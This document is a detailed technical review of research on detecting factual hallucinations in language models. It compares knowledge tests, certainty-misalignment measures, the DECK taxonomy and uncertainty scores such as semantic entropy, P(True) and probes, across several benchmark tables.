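The knowledge test again requires the model to answer a question correctly six times out of six. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 66.0% of TriviaQA questions, gave no correct answer on 30.6%, and gave some correct answers but not all on 3.4%. On Natural Questions the shares were 30.8%, 64.4% and 4.8%. Simhi and colleagues excluded the middle group. They also varied the temperature, the number of samples, the answer length and the worked examples, and found that the classifications of 1,000 questions agreed 92% to 94% of the time on average. Removing the worked examples lowered agreement to about 80%, so the results of even this fairly strict test depend somewhat on the prompt.

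The introductions that provoked errors were more varied this time. Ten simply told the model to be accurate. After one such instruction, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across all models and introductions, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they knew. Different models rarely failed on the same questions. Among questions that both models in a pair knew, the Jaccard similarity of their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, so a single list of error-prone questions would not work for every model.

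It is hard to verify that a model "knows" something it has just got wrong. Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states as it writes. They averaged the states for correct answers and for hallucinated ones, and added a multiple of the difference:

$$E_v' = E_v + \alpha\,(F_v - H_v)$$

$E_v$ is the original state, $F_v$ and $H_v$ are the two averages, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector contains no facts about any particular question, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The gap was sometimes much smaller on Natural Questions. For example, steering Gemma with the Alice-and-Bob introduction corrected 7.3% of errors on known questions and 4.9% on unknown ones.

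This supports the classification on average, but it is weak evidence for individual labels, because steering left roughly four in five of the known-question errors uncorrected. The evidence is also less independent of the classification than it seems. Before the new introduction, the model had answered every known question correctly six times and every unknown question incorrectly six times. The introduction then caused the errors on known questions, so anything that weakens its effect might bring the right answers back.

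The main analysis counts an error as certainty misalignment if the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one after a natural-sounding introduction, with certainty above the threshold. The 56 introductions included plain requests for help and paraphrases of a typical system prompt. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions met this definition. The results for Mistral show how much this share depends on the measure of certainty.

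| Certainty measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

For the base model on Natural Questions, semantic entropy leaves about half as many confident errors as the token measures do. Many answers with a likely first token must therefore change in meaning from sample to sample. This advantage disappears after tuning.

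Simhi and colleagues then graded methods for reducing hallucinations by CM-Score, the share of certainty-misaligned errors that a method catches or corrects. Methods that rely on special prompts, such as an instruction to reflect on the answer, did worst. Methods that withhold an answer when samples disagree or have low probability did better, and probes on the hidden states did better still. The best was a probe trained on data in which the researchers had raised the share of certainty-misaligned errors to 65%. It beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The sampling and probability methods did well on overall accuracy and on errors in general but much worse on certainty-misaligned errors, while the ordinary probe did only slightly worse on them.

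Part of that ranking follows from how Simhi and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers that the model gave with high certainty, which put certainty scores, but not the probe, at a disadvantage. The comparison is good evidence that hidden states contain information about these errors that certainty scores miss, but it exaggerates the probe's advantage on a natural mix of errors. They also provoked all of the errors, which they name as their main limitation because errors that arise on their own may have other triggers.

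### Whether another wording recovers the answer

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* approaches the problem from the other direction. Instead of starting with known answers and trying to break them, the researchers start with questions the model gets wrong and try to get a right answer. They reword the question, change the instruction or alter the way the system draws tokens, without adding any hint. The outcome gives each question one of three labels:

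- **Semantic illusion:** the model answers correctly under at least one of these conditions.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** it never answers correctly, but admits doubt under at least one condition.
- **Confabulation:** it never answers correctly and never admits doubt.

The paper counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The paper treats an answer as confident if its wording contains no explicit doubt, whatever its token probabilities. The two earlier studies instead defined certainty by probabilities and samples, regardless of wording.

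The full protocol uses 30 paraphrases of each question. Three differently worded instructions ask for a short answer, and an optional fourth tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The five decoding settings are one greedy setting and four that combine temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7 with two limits on how unlikely a sampled token can be. Combining these gives 450 conditions per question, or 600 with the fourth instruction.

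Most of that effort is unnecessary. The researchers drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa reached roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding. The labels also varied less than the text across decoding settings. Llama's answers matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

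A careless paraphrase could give the answer away. To check for this, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer $A$ after a paraphrase $V$ with its probability after the original question $Q$:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A\mid V)-\log P(A\mid Q)$$

The difference was centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so leaked hints seem unlikely to explain why only one group recovers.

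The labels still depend on how many prompts are tried. One correct answer changes a question's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, and later failures don't reverse this. The researchers therefore call the confabulation rate an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach. Gemma answers the median semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. If each paraphrase were an independent attempt with a 13% chance of success, ten would all fail 25% of the time and thirty would all fail 1.5% of the time. Real paraphrases are not independent, and the other instructions add more attempts, so this is only a rough guide to how many questions a test with few attempts would mislabel.

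Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. If a model knows nothing about the answer and guesses evenly among twenty plausible candidates, it has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. The question would then count as one where the model has accessible knowledge. A stricter rule, such as requiring several correct answers, would reduce this error but put some questions whose answers the model knows into the confabulation group.

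The knowledge test in *HACK* is much stricter than the re-elicitation test, and the two can disagree. If a model had a 13% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it would fail all six of that study's attempts 43% of the time and count as not knowing the answer. Otherwise the question would almost always fall into the middle group that the researchers dropped. Yet under the re-elicitation test, the error would probably count as a semantic illusion. The confident errors on known questions are also semantic illusions under that test, provided the plain prompt counts as an equivalent one, because the model answers correctly without the new introduction. So a semantic illusion can be an entrenched error under one particular prompt.

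Neither test shows why the answer was wrong. If no prompt recovers the right answer, the model may lack the fact or may have learned a misconception that displaces it. It may even store the fact without ever expressing it, a possibility that Simhi and colleagues raise about their own "unknown" group. These causes would call for different remedies, but the model's answers don't distinguish them. Of the checks in the three studies, steering comes closest to testing a cause because it changes the model's internal states, but it shows only a difference in averages.

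### Two meanings of "confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation means producing false accounts to fill gaps in memory, without intent to deceive. Research on language models has adapted the term in two competing ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for unstable errors, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for wrong answers that none of the tested prompts corrects. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

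It is tempting to treat the definitions as opposites, but they overlap. The table assumes that the model never admits doubt.

| Behaviour | Farquhar and colleagues | *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every prompt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Answers that vary between samples, with the right one under some wordings | Confabulation when wrong | Semantic illusion |
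| The same wrong answer in every sample, but the right one under another wording | Unclear, since only the wording changes the answer | Semantic illusion |

The second row is the most confusing. "Semantic entropy detects confabulations" fairly summarizes the 2024 results if "confabulations" has the first sense, but the second sense includes repeated misconceptions, which semantic entropy cannot detect. The terms "unstable" and "entrenched" avoid this confusion because they describe only what happens when the system samples repeatedly from one prompt.

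### How detectors treat admitted doubt

Researchers endorse the distinction between a hallucination and an admission of doubt more often than they use it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* audits 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, even one that the model flags as a guess, and the other 23 are about unfaithfulness to a source or inconsistency within a response. The audit also classifies 48 of the 91 as dealing with errors that need new knowledge to fix, at least in part. For 41 of these, it records no test of whether a different prompt would have been enough, though for some the question may not have applied.

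The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as an important way to classify hallucinations. The sample was small and voluntary, but the gap between what respondents thought should be done and what they had done is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

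To find out what existing methods detect, the researchers ran 14 of them on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels. Seven of the methods are detectors that rely on an uncertainty estimate, and the table gives their average results. The last column shows the share of flagged errors that a correction step fixed.

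| Fourth instruction ("I don't know") | Label | Share of errors | Mean hallucination score | Missed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Confabulation | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| Absent | Semantic illusion | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Absent | Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Present | Confabulation | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Present | Semantic illusion | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% | 30.4% |
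| Present | Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% | 0.4% |

Answers that express uncertainty get the highest scores and the fewest misses in both halves of the table. The researchers conclude that hallucination detectors respond more to expressed uncertainty than to hallucinations, and they warn that a detector can do well in evaluations just by flagging answers in which the model already expresses doubt.

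That conclusion may be too harsh, because the label applies to the question, while the detector sees only one answer. A model can state a wrong answer flatly in reply to the original question and express doubt only when the fourth instruction invites it to. Including that instruction raises the share of errors labelled as expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%, so for most of these questions the model expressed no doubt under any other prompt. A detector that gives a flatly stated wrong answer a high score is working correctly. On this reading, the detectors are usefully finding doubt that the model would express if asked. The figures without the fourth instruction avoid the problem, but their expressed-uncertainty row is based on only 2% of the errors.

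The same shift explains much of the weakness on confabulations. Without the fourth instruction, the seven detectors miss confabulations about as often as semantic illusions. Across all 14 methods, the detection rate for confabulations is 6% lower. Once the model may say "I don't know", only the few questions on which it never does so stay in the confabulation group, and the detectors miss an average of 50.4% of them. The standard deviation is 33.5 points, so some detectors handle these errors much better than others.

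The gap in correction is wider and more consistent. Flagged semantic illusions turn into right answers about 30% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for confabulations. The gap also appears for methods that do no rewording, including some that act on the model's internal states, so defining confabulations as the errors that rewording cannot fix does not fully explain it. Methods that bring in outside knowledge do best but still correct only about 20% of confabulations.

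When the researchers grouped the uncertainty-based methods by the evidence they use, a different group performed best for each label. Methods that look for doubt in the output were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no sign of doubt. Methods that use hidden states were best at detecting confabulations, and detected them better than semantic illusions however many paraphrases the researchers used to assign the labels. Methods that compare several samples gave the best results for semantic illusions, but for correcting them, not detecting them.

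These groups are small, with two, four and three methods, and they overlap. One method counts as both output-based and hidden-state, and another as both hidden-state and sample-based, so a single strong or weak method could shift two averages. The detection results also cover only wrong answers, so a method that flags nearly everything would catch most confabulations without being penalised for also flagging most correct answers. The ordering does fit *HACK*, where probes on hidden states held up best on confident errors, although the two studies define their hard cases differently.

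## Which scores miss which errors: comparisons on the same questions

The prompt-based studies sort wrong answers by changing the prompt, before testing detectors on them. In *DECK*, Chauhan instead sorts answers by the detectors' scores. This directly predicts which scores will miss a given error, but it also brings back the circularity that the prompt-based studies tried to avoid.

### Four cells and what should catch each one

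DECK uses two axes. Consistency measures how much several sampled answers to the same question agree, and token confidence is derived from token probabilities. A threshold on each axis gives four cells, and the initials of their names spell DECK.

| Cell | Sampled answers | Token confidence | Scores that should catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Independent judge only |
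| Confabulation | Differ | Low | All three families |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probability, judge |

The predictions follow from what each score measures. A consistency score cannot flag a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, and a token-probability score cannot flag one that the model gives with high probability. A judge uses neither signal, but it may make the same mistake when an error is entrenched, so Chauhan predicts that only a judge from a different provider will catch entrenched errors.

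"Confabulation" has yet another meaning here: an unstable error that also has low token confidence. Unstable errors with high confidence are called Drift, which Chauhan describes as a different confident wrong answer in each sample. Taken literally, this is impossible if confidence means the probability of the whole answer, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and at most one can exceed 0.5. But Drift can occur with other measures. A model can assign a high P(True) to several incompatible answers, and the average probability per token can be high for a long answer whose total probability is tiny.

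Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA and HaluEval contain factual questions with reference answers. PopQA has templated questions about people and things, with Wikipedia page-view counts for each subject. The fourth dataset is the unanswerable part of SelfAware. Each answer received 15 scores: six from comparing five samples drawn at a temperature of 1.0, five from token probabilities, and four from judges.

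For each combination of model and dataset, the score with the highest AUROC in each family represents that family, and its threshold is the one that maximizes Youden's J. Both choices use the same questions as the results, which makes the selected scores look slightly better than they would on new questions. As a check, Chauhan also fitted the thresholds on four fifths of the questions and applied them to the rest. The most common cell stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the share of answers in a cell changed by up to 12.4 percentage points.

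In one worked example, Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the totals are enough to reconstruct all four cells. The model answered 295 questions correctly and 205 wrongly. The consistency score measures whether the samples contradict the answer, and the token-confidence score is P(True).

| Cell | Which score flags the answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Both | 119 | 29 |
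| Drift | Consistency only | 23 | 29 |
| Knotted | P(True) only | 28 | 35 |
| Entrenched | Neither | 35 | 202 |

More than half of the errors triggered both scores, but each score also caught some that the other missed. Flagging an answer when either score is triggered catches 83% of errors, compared with 69% for consistency alone and 72% for P(True) alone. But the false-alarm rate also rises, from 20% and 22% to 32%, so Youden's J increases only from 0.50 to 0.51. This is the simplest way to combine the scores, and a better one might gain more.

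### No family of scores wins everywhere

The next table gives the best AUROC in each family on the three answerable datasets. An asterisk means the best "token-probability" score was P(True).

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Token probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 0.810 | 0.791* | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 80.4% | 0.653 | 0.675* | 0.651 |
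| TriviaQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83.2% | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 17.6% | 0.656 | 0.638* | 0.704 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 0.579 | 0.582* | 0.579 |
| HaluEval | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33.4% | 0.571 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 0.666 | 0.695* | 0.770 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| PopQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.5% | 0.787 | 0.686* | 0.728 |

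Token probability leads four times, the judge three times and consistency twice. Many of these leads are too small to matter. For GPT-4o on HaluEval, the three families are within 0.003 of each other, while the 95% confidence intervals extend 0.03 to 0.05 either way. One of the clearer gaps is for Llama on PopQA, where the intervals for the best judge and the best consistency score do not overlap. The token-probability lead for GPT-4o on TriviaQA depends on P(True). Without it, the best token score is 0.617 and consistency leads.

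The judge's three wins are all on answers from Llama, the weakest model. GPT-4o reached 0.844 as a judge of Llama's TriviaQA answers but only 0.573 on its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the outside judge, also reached 0.844 on Llama's answers and 0.651 on GPT-4o's. A judge has an advantage when it knows more than the model it grades, but that can't fully explain the results, because the best judge of GPT-4o's PopQA answers was Llama-3-8B, at 0.744, compared with 0.643 for GPT-4o itself. This fits the prediction that a model has trouble spotting its own misconceptions.

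Scores within a family can differ more than the best scores from different families. For GPT-4o on PopQA, consistency scores based on the same five samples range from 0.575 for exact matching to 0.774 for cosine similarity, which compares vectors representing the samples' meanings. The best scores from the three families differ by less than 0.06. The claim that consistency misses an error is therefore imprecise unless it specifies how the detector compares the answers.

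On TriviaQA, the AUROC of the best scores falls from 0.79–0.84 for Llama to 0.65–0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan attributes this to a shift towards entrenched errors in larger models, which would lower the AUROC because it averages over kinds of error. Grading mistakes could also have contributed. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer after simple clean-up, so a right answer that is worded differently counts as wrong. If this happened to 5% of the right answers, they would make up about 8% of Llama's supposed errors but 22% of GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o makes fewer real ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 on real errors would then appear to have 0.82 on Llama and 0.77 on GPT-4o. This would explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

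The drop also doesn't hold across datasets. GPT-4o's errors were hard to detect on trivia questions, but on PopQA, which asks about entities, the best consistency score and the best token-probability score are each 0.11 higher for GPT-4o than for Llama.

### Two tests of the predicted blind spots

In the first test, Chauhan examines wrong answers that only one of two scores flags. When the two are a consistency score and a token-probability score, every such answer falls under Drift or Knotted, which are by definition the cells where those scores differ. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies instead on disagreements with the judge, which is not used to define the cells.

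The cells still determine the consistency score's result in each comparison with the judge, because the test uses the same score and threshold that define the axis. Consistency therefore flags every error under Drift and Confabulation and misses every error under Entrenched and Knotted. When the two methods disagree, the judge must have caught the error if it is Knotted and missed it if it is Confabulation. The test shows how good the judge is, but it can't show whether consistency scores miss the kinds of errors they are predicted to miss.

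On that reading, the judge's results are mixed. With Llama on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements fall under Knotted or Entrenched, so the judge caught about 65 errors that the consistency score missed. With GPT-4o on PopQA, 70% fall under Confabulation, so the judge missed about 55 errors that the consistency score caught. An appendix presents the GPT-4o result as strong support for the taxonomy and describes Confabulation as the cell where consistency "cannot help". This contradicts DECK's own map, which lists these errors as detectable by all three families. The result is better evidence that judges miss some errors that the map lists as detectable by them.

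*The DECK Taxonomy*, a conference summary of the work, recommends measuring such disagreements on a small validation set to find out whether a judge alone misses errors that another score would catch. That seems useful, because combining two scores that never disagree on errors doesn't catch any more of them. But the measure covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out the false alarms that a second score adds, which cancelled nearly all of the gain in the TriviaQA example above.

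The second test uses the datasets' own labels. Chauhan predicted that questions about popular entities would fall mostly in the Entrenched cell, questions about rare entities in the Confabulation cell, and HaluEval's questions, which are labelled "adversarial", in the Entrenched or Knotted cell. The most common cell matched the prediction in all 12 comparisons, and in 11 of the 12 when the cross-checked thresholds were used.

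The main weakness is that these counts include correct answers. PopQA's 45 popular, 115 rare and 339 intermediate entities add up to 499, the full sample of questions. The test "does not control for response correctness", according to an appendix. Correct answers tend to be confident and consistent. In the TriviaQA example, 202 of the 237 answers in the Entrenched cell were right.

The PopQA result may therefore show only that models know more about popular entities. Of Llama's 45 answers about popular entities, 87% fell in the Entrenched cell, but some or all of those could be correct. The shares for GPT-4o and Gemini were 67% and 53%, and neither model's distribution for popular entities differed clearly from its distribution for intermediate ones. Between 38% and 50% of answers about rare entities fell under Confabulation, but this may show only that the models got more of those questions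 wrong, since wrong answers would tend to fall there.

On HaluEval, overall accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of each model's errors that were in the Entrenched cell. Even if every correct GPT-4o answer was in that cell, about half of its errors must have been there too. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 22% for Llama and 24% for Gemini. Repeating the test on wrong answers alone, which Chauhan mentions as a more conservative version, would show the actual share.

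### Questions that have no answer

Chauhan tested Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini on the 500 unanswerable questions in SelfAware, counting a response as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", and as a confident fabrication otherwise. By this rule, 92.8% of Llama's responses were fabrications, compared with 90.6% of GPT-4o's and 88.0% of Gemini's. These figures are probably too high. "Scientists disagree about this" is a reasonable reply to some unanswerable questions, but it would probably count as a fabrication because it doesn't contain a listed phrase.

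Nearly every score failed. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance, and P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 here. The best of the 15 was the Sonnet judge, at 0.528. Llama's scores reached at most 0.587 and Gemini's at most 0.528. Averaging scores from different families did not help either. Every combination Chauhan tried stayed between 0.41 and 0.61. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and argues that such scores must fail here, because the model gives the same confident fabrication each time and the judge is missing the same knowledge as the model.

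That explanation does not fit the numbers very well. If the scores had lost all variation, their AUROCs would be close to 0.5. P(True)'s AUROC for GPT-4o is far below 0.5, even allowing for its margin of error of 0.065, so it ranks the responses fairly reliably in the wrong order. This is probably because SelfAware has no true answers to rank, so each AUROC compares flat statements with admissions of doubt, which count as correct. It is sensible for a score to give "I don't know" a higher uncertainty than a flat statement, but the test penalises scores that do so.

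The claim that models fabricate answers to such questions still holds, at least in part, despite this objection. But the test doesn't show whether a detector could separate those fabrications from true answers to other questions, as it would have to in practice. Goloburda and colleagues came closer to testing this when they mixed clear questions with ambiguous ones. All 16 scores got worse, but none became useless. Semantic entropy, for example, fell from a PRR of 0.589 to 0.444. This is only indirect evidence, because some of the remaining performance came from ranking the clear questions among themselves, and ambiguous questions are not the same as unknowable ones.

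For GPT-4o and Gemini, all the other consistency scores did worse than chance, so the selection rule picked exact matching. Its AUROC was 0.499 because it gave practically every response a score of zero, meaning that no sample matched another word for word. The threshold still put these responses on the "high consistency" side. The 72% of GPT-4o responses in the Entrenched cell are therefore just the ones with high token confidence, and are not evidence that GPT-4o repeated itself. Llama's 62% does not have this problem, because its consistency score varied.

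Chauhan also checked whether Llama's hidden states contain a signal that the output scores miss. A linear probe trained to recognise correct TriviaQA answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 on other TriviaQA questions but only 0.44 on SelfAware (95% interval 0.35 to 0.52). The probe used a compressed 4-bit version of the model. Repeating the test at 16-bit precision gave almost the same result at the last layer, so compression did not cause the drop on SelfAware.

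| Layer (of 32) | TriviaQA | SelfAware | 95% interval on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.57 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.52 |

After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 remains distinguishable from chance, and its interval starts at 0.51. Chauhan rightly treats this as weak evidence. The probes were also trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, but were tested on separating admissions of doubt from flat statements. Probes trained on SelfAware itself did no better than chance at any layer, but they had only 18 "correct" responses to learn from. These results don't show that the hidden states lack the information.

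### Other comparisons, with other winners

DECK found that no family of scores is always best, and this finding does not depend on its cells. Ye and colleagues compared FLaG with eight baseline scores that need no training. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best in each column in bold. CoQA and TyDiQA-GP supply a passage that contains the answer, while TruthfulQA and TriviaQA do not.

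| Score | What it measures | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.611 | 0.746 | 0.628 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning | 0.581 | **0.794** | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Lexical similarity | Shared word sequences | 0.515 | 0.776 | **0.790** | 0.627 |
| EigenScore | Spread of the samples' hidden states | 0.571 | 0.702 | 0.726 | **0.746** |
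| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between samples | 0.597 | 0.788 | 0.764 | 0.528 |
| Verbalised confidence | A stated number from 0 to 100 | 0.623 | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Self-evaluation | P(True) | 0.520 | 0.790 | 0.641 | 0.743 |
| SPUQ | Agreement after changes to the prompt | **0.645** | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.674 |

A different score does best on each dataset. EigenScore has the best average, 0.686, but choosing the best score for each dataset would give 0.744. On the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two averages are 0.663 and 0.686, so choosing by dataset helps less. These gaps overstate what a user could gain, because choosing the best score each time requires knowing the test results in advance. Ye and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small leads such as semantic entropy's on TriviaQA could be due to chance.

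The largest differences are harder to dismiss. Lexical similarity performs close to chance on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, possibly because the model repeats those misconceptions from sample to sample. On CoQA, lexical similarity reaches 0.790 and semantic entropy only 0.556, although both compare ten samples drawn at the same temperature. The samples must therefore contain evidence of error that is lost when they are grouped by meaning. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the dataset. On TriviaQA, perplexity scores 0.746 for Llama but only 0.527 for Qwen.

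Verbalised confidence looks poor here, but in the study by Goloburda and colleagues it came second among the 16 scores on the clear questions, with a PRR of 0.611, and last on questions with several valid answers, with 0.262. The two studies used different prompts and models, and Goloburda and colleagues found that this score improved with model size. One study's ranking of methods is therefore a poor guide to the ranking in another.

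Results from newer models show how much the method of comparing samples matters. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. It drew ten samples for most questions and grouped answers whose embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, were similar enough. When all the samples fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero. This happened for 39% of the questions that the models got wrong on AmbigQA and 99% of those on a set of financial summaries.

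A semantic entropy of zero does not prove that a model keeps making the same mistake, so we cannot conclude that 99% of the errors on the summaries were entrenched. Two long summaries that differ in one name or figure may be too similar for the grouping step to separate. Pawar and colleagues also computed a score from the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups, so that small differences still count. For GPT-5.4 on the summaries, this score had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. On a task of reading handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.774 and 0.500. These results show that the samples did vary in a way that revealed errors.

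Token probabilities helped detect some wrong answers when all the samples fell into one group. Pawar and colleagues used TopK, a score that combines uncertainty about individual tokens with variation in confidence across the samples. In these cases, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so TopK ranged from fairly helpful to slightly worse than chance.

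No method is best overall in their GPT-5.4 results either, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlaps at least one competitor's. The similarity score without groups was much weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, at 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques. A newer model's errors can therefore be easier to detect with one score, even when semantic entropy remains close to chance.

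A detector's result also depends on what the samples have in common. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of semantic entropy, each based on five answers, on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They gave the model five paraphrases of the question to measure "input ambiguity", repeated the same question with random sampling to measure "decoding randomness", and asked five copies of the model, each fine-tuned slightly differently, to measure "knowledge gaps".

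| Dataset | Model | Paraphrases | Fine-tuned copies | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | **0.731** |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | **0.761** | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | **0.598** | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | **0.500** | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, repeated sampling works best for Llama and paraphrasing works best for Gemma. Some of Gemma's errors apparently stay the same when the model answers one prompt repeatedly but change when the question is reworded. Taparia and colleagues call this sensitivity "input ambiguity", but their paraphrases are meant to preserve the question's meaning, so a clear question can also get a high score. Within the Gemma family, paraphrasing was the better predictor for the 12B and 27B models and sampling was better for the 1B model, with no steady trend in between.

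The "knowledge gaps" score does no better than chance on TriviaQA, where missing knowledge should matter most. The five copies of the model trained on the same data for a single pass and differed only in random seed, so they may have given the same answer to nearly every question. If so, the score is a poor measure of what the model knows.

The GSM8K results are also doubtful because Taparia and colleagues report a calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates, of 0.81 to 0.93. Gaps that large require most answers to be wrong when the score predicts success, or right when it predicts failure. Neither seems likely on grade-school problems, so the grading or the scaling of the scores may be at fault. Taparia and colleagues write in the main text that an answer was correct if it shared enough words with the reference, but in the appendix that the two had to entail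 each other. Because it is unclear how the answers were labelled, the figures are weak evidence about reasoning errors.

The paraphrase and sampling scores are more informative together on TriviaQA. Taparia and colleagues divided the questions into low, medium and high uncertainty on each score. The model failed on 83% of questions where both scores were high, but still failed on 17% where both were low. These failures included questions like the one about Walter Matthau's first film, for which Gemma kept giving the same wrong title.

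## Errors confined to a few words of a long answer

The answer to a trivia question is often just a name, so if the name is wrong, most of the answer is wrong. A biography or summary may contain one wrong date among a hundred correct words, and a detector that gives the whole text one score can miss the error even if the model gave that date a low probability.

### Averages and minima

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. Ninety-nine have a log-probability of −0.1, which is a probability of about 0.90. The remaining token is a wrong date with a log-probability of −4, or a probability of about 0.02. The mean is

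$$\frac{99\times(-0.1)+(-4)}{100}=-0.139$$

A second answer is correct throughout, but its wording is slightly less predictable, so its mean log-probability is −0.15. The correct answer therefore scores as more suspect than the one with the wrong date. The wrong date lowers the first answer's mean by only 0.039, and the effect shrinks as the answer gets longer. In a ten-token answer, the same date would bring the mean down to −0.49.

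The obvious alternative is to score an answer by its least probable token. *HD-NDEs* (2025) lists this rule among its baselines, alongside the mean. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, the score is

$$u_{\text{max}}=\max_j\,(-\log p_j)$$

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to hidden states. It uses the hidden state at the least probable token, so that function words predicted with high confidence do not obscure the signal from a wrong name. A variant uses the five least probable tokens, which makes it less sensitive to a single outlier.

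Under this rule, the answer with the wrong date scores 4. But if the correct answer contains a rare surname with a probability of 0.01, it scores 4.6 and again looks worse. This is more likely in long answers. If 1% of correct tokens have a log-probability below −4, independently of one another, the chance that a correct answer contains at least one such token is about 10% for ten tokens and 63% for 100.

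Correct names can have low probabilities for reasons unrelated to their truth. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an actress's biography that lists three of her films. The films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible at the start of the list and none has a high probability.

Some methods fall between the mean and the minimum. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores an answer by its least confident pair of neighbouring words, averaging the confidences within each pair. If one word has a confidence of 0.01 and its neighbour 0.9, their arithmetic mean is 0.455 and their geometric mean is 0.095, so a single improbable word lowers the arithmetic mean much less. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the AUROC by about 0.20 on 899 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents, but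 made little difference on ordinary question answering.

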